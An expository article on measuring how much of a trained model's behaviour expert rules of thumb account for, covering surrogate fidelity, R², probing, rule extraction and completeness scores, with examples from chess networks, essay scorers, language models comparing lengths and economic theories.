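# Measuring how completely expert heuristics account for a trained model's behaviour

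## What is compared, and the parts of every test

Experts in many fields work by rules of thumb, and neural networks now learn the same tasks from data, often without being given the rules. Several methods measure how much of a trained network's behaviour the experts' rules account for. In chess, for example, a network takes in a position and returns a score, say a number between −1 (the player to move will surely lose) and 1 (the player will surely win). A human coach judges the same position by material, the total value of each side's pieces; mobility, the number of squares those pieces can go to; and king safety, how open each king is to attack. Chess programs have long computed such things as numbers. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) lists all three among the top-level terms that the chess engine Stockfish used to evaluate a position. Applied to this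 example, the methods measure how much of the network's score the coach's rules account for.

Someone about to rely on a model has a practical reason to ask how much of its output the rules account for. If they account for most of it, an expert can judge in advance where the model will do well, and can look hard at the cases where it departs from them. Others want to learn from the model. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, so the moves that the coach's rules don't account for could be mistakes, but they could also reflect chess knowledge that no human has yet. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They showed examples of what they found to four top grandmasters, who afterwards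 seemed better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate a system's behaviour in more situations. Almost nobody could follow a printout of every parameter and operation in the network, though it would be perfectly complete. Three rules are easy to follow but may miss most of what the network does. Gilpin and colleagues think it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot see. Measuring what the rules miss is one way to show those limits.

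### From rules to a number

The simplest test starts with a large collection of positions. For each one, the researcher records the network's score v and computes the coach's rules as numbers. The next step is to look for weights that bring a formula such as

v̂ = w₁ · material + w₂ · mobility + w₃ · king safety + b

as close as possible to v across the collection. Linear regression is the standard procedure for finding these weights, usually by making the sum of the squared errors as small as it can be. The resulting formula is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the network, and its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did almost exactly this with AlphaZero's network and six rules taken from Stockfish. They also passed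 the weighted sum through an S-shaped function, tanh, which keeps the prediction between −1 and 1 like the network's own score.

A formula with enough weights can match chance patterns in the positions used to fit it. Researchers therefore judge it on held-out data, examples not used in the fitting. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues fitted their weights on 100,000 positions. Their preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports a held-out set of 30,000.

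For a numerical target like v, the usual measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

Here v̄ is the average of the network's scores, so the lower sum is the squared error from guessing that average for every position. Suppose the network scores four positions at 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and the rules predict 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. Each prediction is off by 0.1, so the upper sum is 0.04. The average is zero, so the lower sum is 0.80 and R² is 0.95. A perfect prediction gets 1 and the constant guess gets 0, but a bad surrogate can score below zero on held-out data. R² compares the rules with a perfect prediction. Completeness instead measures the rules' improvement over a naive guess as a share of the largest improvement possible, which allows for the chance that a perfect prediction is impossible.

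Some targets are yes or no, such as whether the network chooses to capture a piece. A common measure for these is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the rules give a higher score to a randomly chosen position where the network captures than to one where it does not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

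None of this requires looking inside the network, but probing does. A network computes in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The AlphaZero network has 20 layers in its main body, with 16,384 activations in each. A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that researchers train to predict a concept from these activations without changing the network. A concept here means any property of the input that experts recognise and that someone can compute or label, such as king safety.

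It is easy to read too much into a high probe score. The board already determines king safety, and McGrath and colleagues point out that a layer can't add information missing from the input, only make existing information easier to extract. They therefore compared each probe with one trained on the raw board and one trained on an untrained version of the same network. The probe also has to stay simple. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a flexible enough probe may learn to compute the concept on its own, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the network.

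### Five questions that are easy to confuse

There are at least five questions to ask about the coach's rules and the network, and people often present an answer to one as an answer to another.

1. Are the rules right about chess, so that positions they rate highly really are good ones?
2. Do the rules predict the network's outputs?
3. Has the network learned each rule, so that its score drops, say, when a king loses its cover and little else changes?
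4. Can a probe read the rules' concepts from the network's activations?
5. Does the network use those concepts in producing its score?

Whether the coach's rules are right does not depend on the network. They are clearly right to some degree, since the difference in material alone lets a very simple model predict the winner much better than chance (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025, *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*). But they are not the best evaluation available. Stockfish's older evaluation computed its value from concepts that, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, experts had handcrafted and then tuned by testing. The Stockfish team removed it in version 16.1 and switched entirely to neural networks. So when a network differs from the coach, the coach may well be wrong.

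High fidelity is also no evidence that the rules are true. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. In thousands of them, the winning move ranked first in the network's middle layers, but a different move, usually a quieter one, ranked first in the final output. The late layers gave more weight to safe play, and when the researchers pushed the activations against that tendency, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The single rule "keep your king safe" might predict the network's moves in such positions rather well, but it would be wrong about the best move.

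The network could also have learned all three of the coach's rules and still owe most of its score to other things. Schut and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. Coverage, the share of the expert rules that the model has learned, is the overlap as a fraction of H. The share of the model that the rules explain is the overlap as a fraction of M. Nobody can count the contents of either circle, so the diagram can't give a value for either share, but it shows how coverage can be complete while most of the network remains unexplained.

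A probe can read a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, and this gap has caused the most trouble for research on probes. Activations can hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which nothing later in the network uses. A likely example in AlphaZero is imbalance, a Stockfish term that adjusts the material count for how different types of pieces work together. McGrath and colleagues could read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it had a weight of about zero when they predicted the network's score from their six rules. This is consistent with imbalance playing no direct part in the score, although early layers could still use it to compute something else.

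A large weight on mobility would not have shown that the network uses it either. The side with more pieces usually has more squares to move them to, so a surrogate built on mobility alone would predict a network that only counted material fairly well. Testing whether the network uses mobility requires changing the relevant activations and checking whether the score moves as expected. Even a causal effect doesn't guarantee that a feature decides the move. In the Leela puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's look-ahead to the winning continuation was both readable and causally active, yet the network played a different move.

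### The choices behind a score

When a researcher reports that the coach's rules account for 60% of a network's score, the figure depends on several choices the researcher could have made differently.

One part of every test is the heuristic set, the list of rules under test, each written as a function that a computer can evaluate on any input. Experts may not agree on how to define a rule. Grandmasters disagree about "king safety", for example, and different engines, or different versions of one engine, compute it differently. McGrath and colleagues used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8 together with 116 concepts of their own, and they concede in their preprint that taking Stockfish as the ground truth is arbitrary. A low score may therefore mean only that somebody formulated the rule badly.

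The surrogate also needs a way to combine the rules. A weighted sum gives a pawn the same value whether or not the king is under attack, whereas a coach would say the value depends on the king's safety. A decision tree can represent that dependence through a series of threshold questions, such as "is the king exposed?" followed by "who has more material?". A more flexible surrogate will tend to fit better, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the fit comes from the coach's rules.

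The target output is the quantity that the rules have to account for. McGrath and colleagues predicted the score that AlphaZero's network alone gives a position. The full program also searches through possible continuations before it moves, so their result doesn't cover its actual play. Even for a fixed model, "matching" the output can mean several things. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that can stand in for networks trained on tables of data, sets four requirements. The rule's graded outputs must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more. Its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's. It must agree with the network case by case, since a rule can reach the same accuracy by getting different cases right. And it must still match the network after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network the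 rule names. This last requirement concerns whether the network uses the rule, and a rule could meet the other three and fail it.

Measured fidelity can depend heavily on which inputs are sampled. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from the much stronger requirement that the surrogate equal the model on every possible input. Nobody can check every chess position, so the result always describes a sample, and fidelity can vary a great deal between regions. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested simple surrogates around 50 points near the boundary where a neural network's decision flips. On a score that measures improvement over a constant guess, the surrogates averaged 0.74 overall, but 0.26 in the innermost region and 0.79 in the outermost. Similarly, a chess sample full of lopsided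 games, where counting pieces is nearly enough to predict the model's output, would give a fidelity figure that is a poor guide to the balanced positions people want explained.

The last part is the error measure. McGrath and colleagues fitted their weights by minimising absolute errors because, according to the preprint, minimising squared errors made the piece values systematically too low. The choice of measure can matter far more when the surrogate is used to make decisions. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still lead to the worst possible choice. In a chess version of its construction, the network scores half of 1,000 candidate moves at 1 and half at 0. The surrogate matches every score except that of one bad move, which the network scores at 0 and the surrogate at 1.1. The surrogate's R² is 0.995, but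 anyone who plays the move it rates highest will play the bad one. The same theorem covers the opposite case, in which a surrogate's scores are so inaccurate that R² is hugely negative, but it still ranks the best move first.

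## Writing expert rules as functions and predicting the model from them

Essay graders work from a rubric, a written description of good writing. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained neural networks to reproduce human graders' scores, then tried to predict the networks' scores from the kind of qualities that rubrics describe. They had about 12,700 school essays for each of three writing tasks. For each task, one network scored Expression (roughly, the style of the writing) and another scored Conventions (roughly, its correctness). Their procedure has the same four steps as the chess example.

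### The procedure, step by step

The first step is to write each rule as a function, which here takes an essay and returns a number. Hemenway and Wolfe wrote 61 of these. Some qualities are easy to convert, such as sentence variety, which becomes the variance of sentence length. Others can only be roughly approximated. Their measure of evidence counts words from a fixed list that tend to mark references to a text, and combines the count with a term that rises with the number of sentences, up to five. An essay could score well on this measure without supporting any of its claims. The measure they labelled average word frequency depends only on word length.

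Even a careful translation of a rule into a function can accidentally capture a second rule. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used three heuristics to predict the probabilities that language models give to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. They measured closeness of meaning with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for related words. They tried embeddings trained on Wikipedia and others trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The Common Crawl measure had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with word frequency, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for the Wikipedia measure. Anyone using the Common Crawl measure would therefore partly be testing whether the model favours common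 words.

Next, the researcher runs the model on a large sample of inputs and records each output. The researcher no longer uses the human grades, although Hemenway and Wolfe's networks agreed with them fairly well (0.78 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the procedure only requires running the model, it also works on models whose internals only the company can see. Language models can now carry out much of this procedure. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 medical prediction models using only queries, in a median of 16 minutes per run. By R², its surrogates were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32. The neural networks were the hardest to imitate, but the lowest average R² for any model was still 0.923.

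The third step is to fit a surrogate that predicts the recorded outputs from the rules. Hemenway and Wolfe compared four ways of using the same 61 numbers, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and composites built from theory. They tested each on held-out essays. The random forest did best for all six networks, with R² between 0.81 and 0.95. This shows that the 61 numbers hold most of the information needed to predict the networks' outputs. Because the random forest is so flexible, the result is weaker evidence that the networks score essays as graders do.

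Hemenway and Wolfe checked fidelity before looking at which features mattered, because if a surrogate predicts badly, its weights describe the surrogate and not the network. They then matched the important features to the rubrics. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance for Expression but 12% to 18% for Conventions, although the Conventions surrogates were faithful too. The Conventions networks may mostly respond to things outside their rubric. But the feature list was also weak here, with only a few crude checks for grammar and punctuation, and the researchers treat the percentages as dependent on their own matching.

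Interpreting a high score also requires checking what information the rules use. Michaelov and colleagues report that their three heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in word probabilities on sentences that none of the models had seen in training. The 98% is the maximum over more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training. The rule "how often does this word follow the previous four?" is short, but computing it takes counts from the model's entire training text, and no human expert knows those counts.

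### Rule extraction and the measure of fidelity

Researchers were describing neural networks by rules long before today's language models. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers. Many date from the 1990s, after which the number fell before rising again in recent years. Most of these researchers had no expert rules to test and searched for whatever rules would describe the network. This changes what a score means, because a low score for a fixed list of expert rules can be a finding about the network, whereas someone extracting rules can keep adding them until the score is high or the list is too long to read.

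Some extraction methods use the network's internal weights, deriving rules for each unit and then combining them, while others treat the network as a black box. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a black-box method that grows a decision tree to imitate a network. An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it branches, because fewer examples reach each new question. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that fit the branch and running the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing each question.

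Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same classification. On a heart-disease dataset, a tree with at most 15 questions agreed with its network on 94.1% of patients. The tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree learned directly from the data by a standard method. Apparently, the network had smoothed out some of the noise in the 303 patient records, which made the tree learned from it more accurate. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves short sets of rules to imitate a network, reports the same advantage for rules fitted to the network over rules fitted to the original data.

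Accuracy and fidelity can still conflict, because where the network is wrong, the rules can't both match it and be right. Zhou concludes that researchers had mixed up two aims, and that they should ignore fidelity when using a network to get good, readable rules but ignore accuracy when trying to understand the network. In the second case, rules that are more accurate than the network are even a cause for concern, because they don't describe how it works. Short rule sets in *NeuroRule* sometimes generalise better than the network to unfamiliar inputs, which is useful for prediction but means that the rules no longer describe the network on those inputs.

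For numerical outputs, R² replaces percentage agreement, and the same gap appears. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network had an R² of 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them had 0.78. So the small part of the network's output that the surrogate missed included what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

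Percentage agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If a network rejects 95% of loan applications, a rule that rejects everybody has a fidelity of 95%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the remedy of computing fidelity separately for each class, which gives this rule 100% for rejections and 0% for approvals. Another remedy is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and would give the rule zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* uses kappa for its case-by-case requirement, with a threshold of 0.8.

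With enough rules, perfect fidelity is possible, at least for small networks. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses networks built from a common type of unit, which passes on its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. For all inputs that make the same units positive, the whole network computes a single weighted sum. The algorithm goes layer by layer to find which combinations of input values belong to each such case, then writes the result as a list of rules. In the paper's toy example, a network that judges whether tomatoes are ripe by colour and size reduces to two rules, that a red, medium tomato is ripe and that a red, big tomato is ripe, with every other tomato unripe. The list agrees with the network on every possible input, which makes it what *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls a "faithful" surrogate.

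The rule sets can be very long. On census data with nine features, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, a network with only nine hidden units needed 12,802 rules. When Lal and Mithal kept only the rules that applied to at least one person in the training data, 553 remained, and these still matched 99.2% of the network's decisions on test data. Even the shorter set is more than most people would want to read.

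The shorter list may leave out exactly what people want to know. On a dataset about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, dropping the unused rules cut the list from 182 to 163, and the remaining rules matched 94.5% of the network's decisions. They matched only 53.8% of the decisions the network got wrong. TREPAN's tree matched 95.1% overall and 38.5% of the errors. The network was right 96.2% of the time, so its errors were too rare to have much effect on the overall figure. The percentages fit a total of only 13 errors, so the comparison is rough. Still, people often want an explanation to find out why a model goes wrong, and a fidelity of 95% is a poor guide to how well the rules would help them do that.

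El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list "completeness" among the measures of rule quality, but they mean the share of inputs to which the rules apply. A list of rules can apply to every input and still predict the network's output badly on all of them.

### How language models compare lengths

To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a careful person converts both to the same unit. A hurried person might compare only the numbers and choose 110 cm, or compare only the units and choose 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested which of these methods best predicts language models' behaviour. Their study is an unusually clean example of the procedure because the correct rule is known exactly and is compared with the heuristics on equal terms.

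Take two quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂, in units of size s₁ and s₂. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), the correct comparison is a sum of two differences:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The left quantity is larger when the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is about 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer. Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if following it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. The number difference and the unit difference are both heuristics in this sense, but their sum isn't.

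The models did well when the margin was large and worse as it approached zero. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was between 10 and 100 times the other, and between 75% and 79% for near ties. A near tie is a comparison with a margin within 0.2 of zero, so the larger quantity is less than 1.6 times the smaller.

Their target output was the log-probability the model gives to answering with the left quantity minus the log-probability for the right one, each averaged over the tokens in the answer. Unlike the model's choice alone, this difference shows how strongly the model favours one answer. They then fitted a separate surrogate for each of 33 sets of cues using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Each surrogate had 20,000 comparisons for fitting, 1,000 for choosing the penalty strength and 5,000 for the final score.

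The sets correspond to different ideas of what the model might be doing. One contains only the correct margin. Another has the size of each quantity on a common scale, as if the model had converted the units first. Several use the number difference and the unit difference as separate cues, in different codings: the exact values, only the signs (which side has the bigger number, and which has the bigger unit), or a series of thresholds, such as whether the number difference is above 1. The largest set puts all the heuristic cues together, including which particular units appear. These are the results for metric lengths with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model:

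| Cues given to the surrogate | R², all examples | R², near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number and unit differences, exact values | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Number and unit differences, signs only | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Number and unit differences, thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

### Why the coding of a rule matters

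Among near ties, the two cues explain 6% of the variation when coded as exact differences and 76% when coded as signs. The signs predict better, even though they discard all information about size, because of how a weighted sum treats the two codings.

The margin is 0.04 whether 110 cm is compared with 100 cm or with 1 m, so a surrogate built on the margin has to make the same prediction for both comparisons. A surrogate built on the exact differences could in principle separate them by giving numbers and units different weights. But letting the weights differ only raised R² from 0.690 to 0.712 over all examples, so the best weights were probably close to equal, and with equal weights the sum is the margin. The signs do separate the two comparisons. The left number is bigger in both, but the units match in the first, while the left unit is smaller in the second.

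Metric length units differ by at least a factor of ten, so in any near tie between different units the bigger number must come with the smaller unit. The sign surrogate can therefore make only four different predictions among near ties, depending on whether the units match and which side has the bigger number. If four values account for 76% of the variation, the model's preference must depend heavily on those two facts, which the margin leaves out. Used alone, each sign predicts near ties worse than a constant guess would.

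A researcher who had tried only the exact differences would have concluded that number and unit cues hardly matter near ties. The exact differences contained the information, but a weighted sum couldn't use it. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the linear surrogate with a small neural network, the exact differences reached 0.736 on near ties. A low score may therefore reflect a problem with the coding or the surrogate rather than the rule. Trying several codings is the obvious remedy, but the best one's score will be slightly inflated unless it is measured on fresh inputs.

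The small neural network also tests the correct rule more fairly because it can fit a curve. The rule's earlier score of 0.022 was low partly because the surrogate fitted a straight line to a response that may be steep around zero and flat further out. With the network, the correct margin reached 0.356 on near ties, and the two quantities on a common scale reached 0.359. Both scores are still about half of what the number and unit differences achieved with the same kind of surrogate. The correct rule determines which answer the model should give, but it can be a poor account of how strongly the model favours each answer, even when the model is usually right.

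The average over all examples would not show any of this. The correct margin scores a fairly high 0.690 on that average because most comparisons in the sample are easy. When one length is a thousand times the other, most accounts predict the same answer, so they all score well. In one variant, Sasaki and colleagues passed each cue through an S-shaped curve before fitting. The correct margin then scored 0.827 over all examples, compared with 0.816 for the number and unit differences, but on near ties it scored only 0.091, compared with 0.731. Choosing between the two accounts by the overall figure would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. Competing accounts can be told apart only on inputs where their predictions differ, and a sample drawn for other reasons may contain few of these.

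To separate what the heuristics add from what the correct rule already explains, the paper uses a partial R²:

partial R² = (R² of margin and cues together − R² of margin alone) / (1 − R² of margin alone)

This is the share of the correct rule's unexplained variation that the extra cues explain. It has the same form as completeness, with the correct rule in place of the naive guess. For the signs it is 0.439 over all examples. The margin alone leaves 0.310 of the variation unexplained, and adding the signs explains 44% of that, for a combined R² of about 0.83. The signs alone reach an R² of 0.817, so the correct rule adds only about 0.01.

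Cues that predict poorly by themselves can still have a high partial R². Thresholds on the number difference alone have a lower R² than the correct margin, at 0.643, but a partial R² of 0.386, because they carry information that the margin lacks. Adding cues does not always improve prediction. The full set of heuristics, which includes the signs, does better than the signs alone over all examples but worse on near ties (0.687 versus 0.763). The researchers fitted each surrogate once, to the whole range of comparisons, so its weights mostly suit the easy cases.

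The pattern held for the other models they tested, including larger ones, and for imperial lengths and masses. The exception was a mix of metric and imperial lengths, where the signs alone fell to −0.060 on near ties and thresholds reached only 0.303. A likely reason is that the sign coding treats a metre against a yard, which differ by about 9%, the same as a mile against a millimetre. The full set of heuristics still reached 0.636. A coding that works in one setting can therefore fail in a similar one even if the model is doing much the same thing in both. All these results are for models that answer immediately. A related model that reasons in writing first often converts the units explicitly.

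Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the network by replacing the parts of its activations that they had matched to the number and unit differences with those from other examples. The model then gave the predicted answer 89% of the time, compared with 78% to 81% when they did the same for three alternative accounts. However, they compared only the candidates on their list, and they say their methods don't rule out other mechanisms, including exact unit conversion.

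## Completeness as a share of what could be explained

A surrogate's score shows how well a set of rules predicts a model, but not how much better any other account could do. Economists have the same difficulty with theories of human behaviour. People often respond differently to the same choice, so a large error can come from a bad theory or from that variation. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting whether a stock will rise, but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

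Their remedy is to place a theory's error between two others:

completeness = (naive error − theory error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

A theory gets a completeness of 0 if it does no better than the naive error, which is the error of a guess that uses no theory, such as always predicting the average. It gets 1 if it matches the best achievable error, which is the lowest average error that any prediction could reach from the same information. A theory can get 1 even if its predictions are often far off.

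*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2021), a later version of the paper, gives an example of why the ceiling matters. An event depends on two yes-or-no features, and a theory predicts that each feature adds 50 percentage points to the event's probability. In one world the theory is exactly right. In another, one feature adds 10 points and the other adds 90. If all four combinations of features are equally common, the theory's average squared error is 0.125 in both worlds, but the lowest possible error is 0.125 in the first and 0.045 in the second. Always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.25 in both, so the theory's completeness is 1 in the first world and 0.61 in the second.

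### Estimating the ceiling with a lookup table

A lookup table can estimate the best possible prediction when the data contain many observations of each distinct input. The table has one row per input, which predicts the average outcome for that input in the training data. Since the table imposes no particular relationship between inputs and outcomes, almost all of its error on held-out data comes from variation that the inputs can't account for.

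Fudenberg and colleagues applied this to data on how people value gambles. For each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes, 179 students had stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing. The naive guess was the lottery's expected value, its average payout. In the leading theory, cumulative prospect theory, people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. Expected utility theory, the older standard, allows only for a general attitude to risk.

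| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (floor) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table (ceiling) | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory's error was 67.38 and the lookup table's was 65.58, so prospect theory achieved 36.43 of a possible reduction of 38.23. Nearly all of its remaining error comes from people giving different answers about the same lottery, which no prediction based on the lottery alone could capture. The 2021 version has slightly different figures, with an error of 68.43 and a completeness of 92%.

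Theories of how people perceive randomness did much worse. 471 people typed strings of eight coin flips and tried to make them look random. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. People switch between heads and tails too often, and the best existing theory used this tendency to reduce the squared error from 0.25 to 0.2492. That is 0.3% of the improvement that perfect prediction would bring. But nobody could perfectly predict people who are imitating a coin, and even the lookup table, with a row for each of the 128 possible sequences of seven flips, only reduced the error to 0.2441. The theory is therefore 14% complete. The introduction to the 2019 draft gives 24%, but the draft's own results and the 2021 version both give 14%.

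The lookup table needs a lot of data. The full set had about 170 strings for each beginning. When Fudenberg and colleagues used a random tenth of it, the table's error averaged 0.2592, which is worse than guessing. Where inputs rarely repeat, researchers can use a flexible machine-learning method instead. On the lotteries, a collection of decision trees had an error of 65.65, almost the same as the table's. But such a method may predict less accurately than is possible, which would make theories look more complete than they are.

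The ceiling also depends on what information the predictions may use. When the researchers sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and made a separate table for each group, the lookup error fell to 55.45. Improving the predictions of a nearly complete theory will require new information of this kind, while a theory with low completeness can still be improved with the information already in use.

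### From people to trained models

A trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Its score for a chess position has no noise, so the best achievable error given the full position is zero. With squared error, and the average score v̄ as the floor, completeness becomes

(Σ(v − v̄)² − Σ(v − v̂)²) / (Σ(v − v̄)² − 0) = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

If a trained model always gives the same output for the same input, the heuristics' R² on held-out positions is already a completeness score. Human behaviour is noisy, so completeness there is the theory's R² divided by the highest R² that any theory could reach. Noise also affects the score if the target is a word that a language model samples from its probabilities, but researchers can avoid this by predicting the probabilities themselves. Researchers also use a ratio of the same form for concepts inside a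 network.

The ceiling is lower if the prediction may use only the rules' values. Let f be the model's output and c the list of rule values for an input, here material, mobility and king safety. Two positions can have the same c but different scores, and any formula built on the rules must make the same prediction for both. The best it can do is predict the average score of all positions with those values, written E[f|c]. The highest possible R² is therefore

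Var(E[f|c]) / Var(f)

The highest R² that a formula using only the rules can reach is the share of the variance in the model's output that lies between groups of inputs with different rule values. The rules can't explain the variance within a group, because its inputs all have the same rule values. Suppose the network scores four positions at 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and that the first two have identical rule values, as do the last two. The best predictions are then 0.4 for the first pair and −0.4 for the second. The prediction for each position is off by 0.2, so the squared errors add up to 0.16, compared with 0.80 for guessing the average. The highest possible R² is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 0.8.

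The coin-flip data include a real case of such a partial ceiling. Fudenberg and colleagues built lookup tables that used only part of the information in the first seven flips. A table based on the number of heads achieved 59% of the full table's improvement, and one based on the last four flips achieved 36%. The best theory achieved 14%, although it could use the whole sequence.

### Separating the causes of a shortfall

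With both ceilings, a researcher can divide a shortfall by its cause. The numbers below are invented, for the coach's three rules and a chess network:

| Prediction of the network's score | R² (invented) | Gap to the next row | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach's own weights | 0.55 | 0.15 | Wrong weights |
| Weights refitted to the network | 0.70 | 0.12 | Missing interactions |
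| Best possible function of the same rule values | 0.82 | 0.18 | Missing information |
| The network itself | 1 | | |

The coach might count a knight as worth three pawns and an exposed king as equivalent to losing two. Because the coach counts in pawns and the network's scores run from −1 to 1, the researcher should allow one overall scaling factor and a constant. Otherwise the difference in units would count against the coach in the first row. The gap of 0.15 then means the coach weights the three rules differently from the network.

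The second gap covers whatever a weighted sum can't express, such as material mattering less when the king is under attack. It also includes nonlinear effects within a single rule, since an extra rook probably changes the score less when a player is already far ahead. The third gap comes from what the three rules don't measure, such as a weak pawn structure, and no way of combining the three numbers would close it. If most of the shortfall is in the third gap, the list needs new rules, and perhaps no expert knows them yet.

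In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) tried to find out why existing theories of the coin-flip data had achieved about 15% of the possible improvement. The theories either left out important features or combined features badly. To test this, the researchers let standard machine-learning algorithms combine features that people had devised from earlier work on randomness. The algorithms predicted nearly as well as the lookup table, which suggests that the field roughly knew the right features but had not found good ways to combine them.

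The third row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because a flexible function can recover missing information from rules correlated with it. Suppose the network's score depends on whether the queens are on the board, and the coach has no rule about this. Very high mobility is rare without a queen, so a flexible function can use mobility to guess whether the queens are there. The improvement would look like an interaction among the coach's rules, but it would come from a missing rule. Refitted weights can hide a missing rule too, though a weighted sum has fewer ways to do so.

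The formula for the ceiling becomes useless with many finely graded rules. If no two inputs have the same rule values, each group contains a single input, E[f|c] equals f, and the ceiling is 1 whatever the rules are. The 61 numbers that Hemenway and Wolfe computed for each essay probably have this problem. A surrogate fitted to a limited sample can't reach that ceiling on new inputs, so the score in the third row depends heavily on the choice of surrogate and the amount of data.

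One check is to try to predict the suspected missing feature from the rule values. If a flexible function can tell from the coach's three numbers whether the queens are on the board, some of the 0.82 may come from missing information. The researcher can also add the feature as an explicit rule. If the refitted weighted sum then performs as well as the flexible function, the supposed interactions were probably a substitute for that rule.

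### How the inputs and the floor change the score

A theory's completeness can vary widely across inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues tested the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, a theory in which players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take, on games in which two players each choose one of three actions and the two choices determine both payoffs. For every game in their data, the theory predicted the action that pays best on average against an opponent who chooses at random. It was 68% complete on 359 games in which no action was always worse than another, and 97% complete on 175 games in which the predicted action had a large advantage over the next best.

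In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) proves that the overall score is a weighted average of the scores on single inputs. Each input's weight is proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by its room for improvement, which is the naive error minus the best achievable error. If the model is deterministic and the naive prediction is its average output, the room for improvement is the squared distance between the model's output and that average. For example, if the average is 0, a lopsided position that the network scores at 0.9 has room of 0.81, and a nearly balanced one that it scores at 0.1 has room of 0.01. If both are equally common, the lopsided position counts 81 times as much.

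So even a sample with equal numbers of lopsided and balanced positions gives an R² that mostly reflects the lopsided ones. The overall R² can be high even when predictions on close cases are poor, as they were for near ties in the study of how language models compare lengths. Balanced positions therefore need a separate score, with the average for those positions as the floor.

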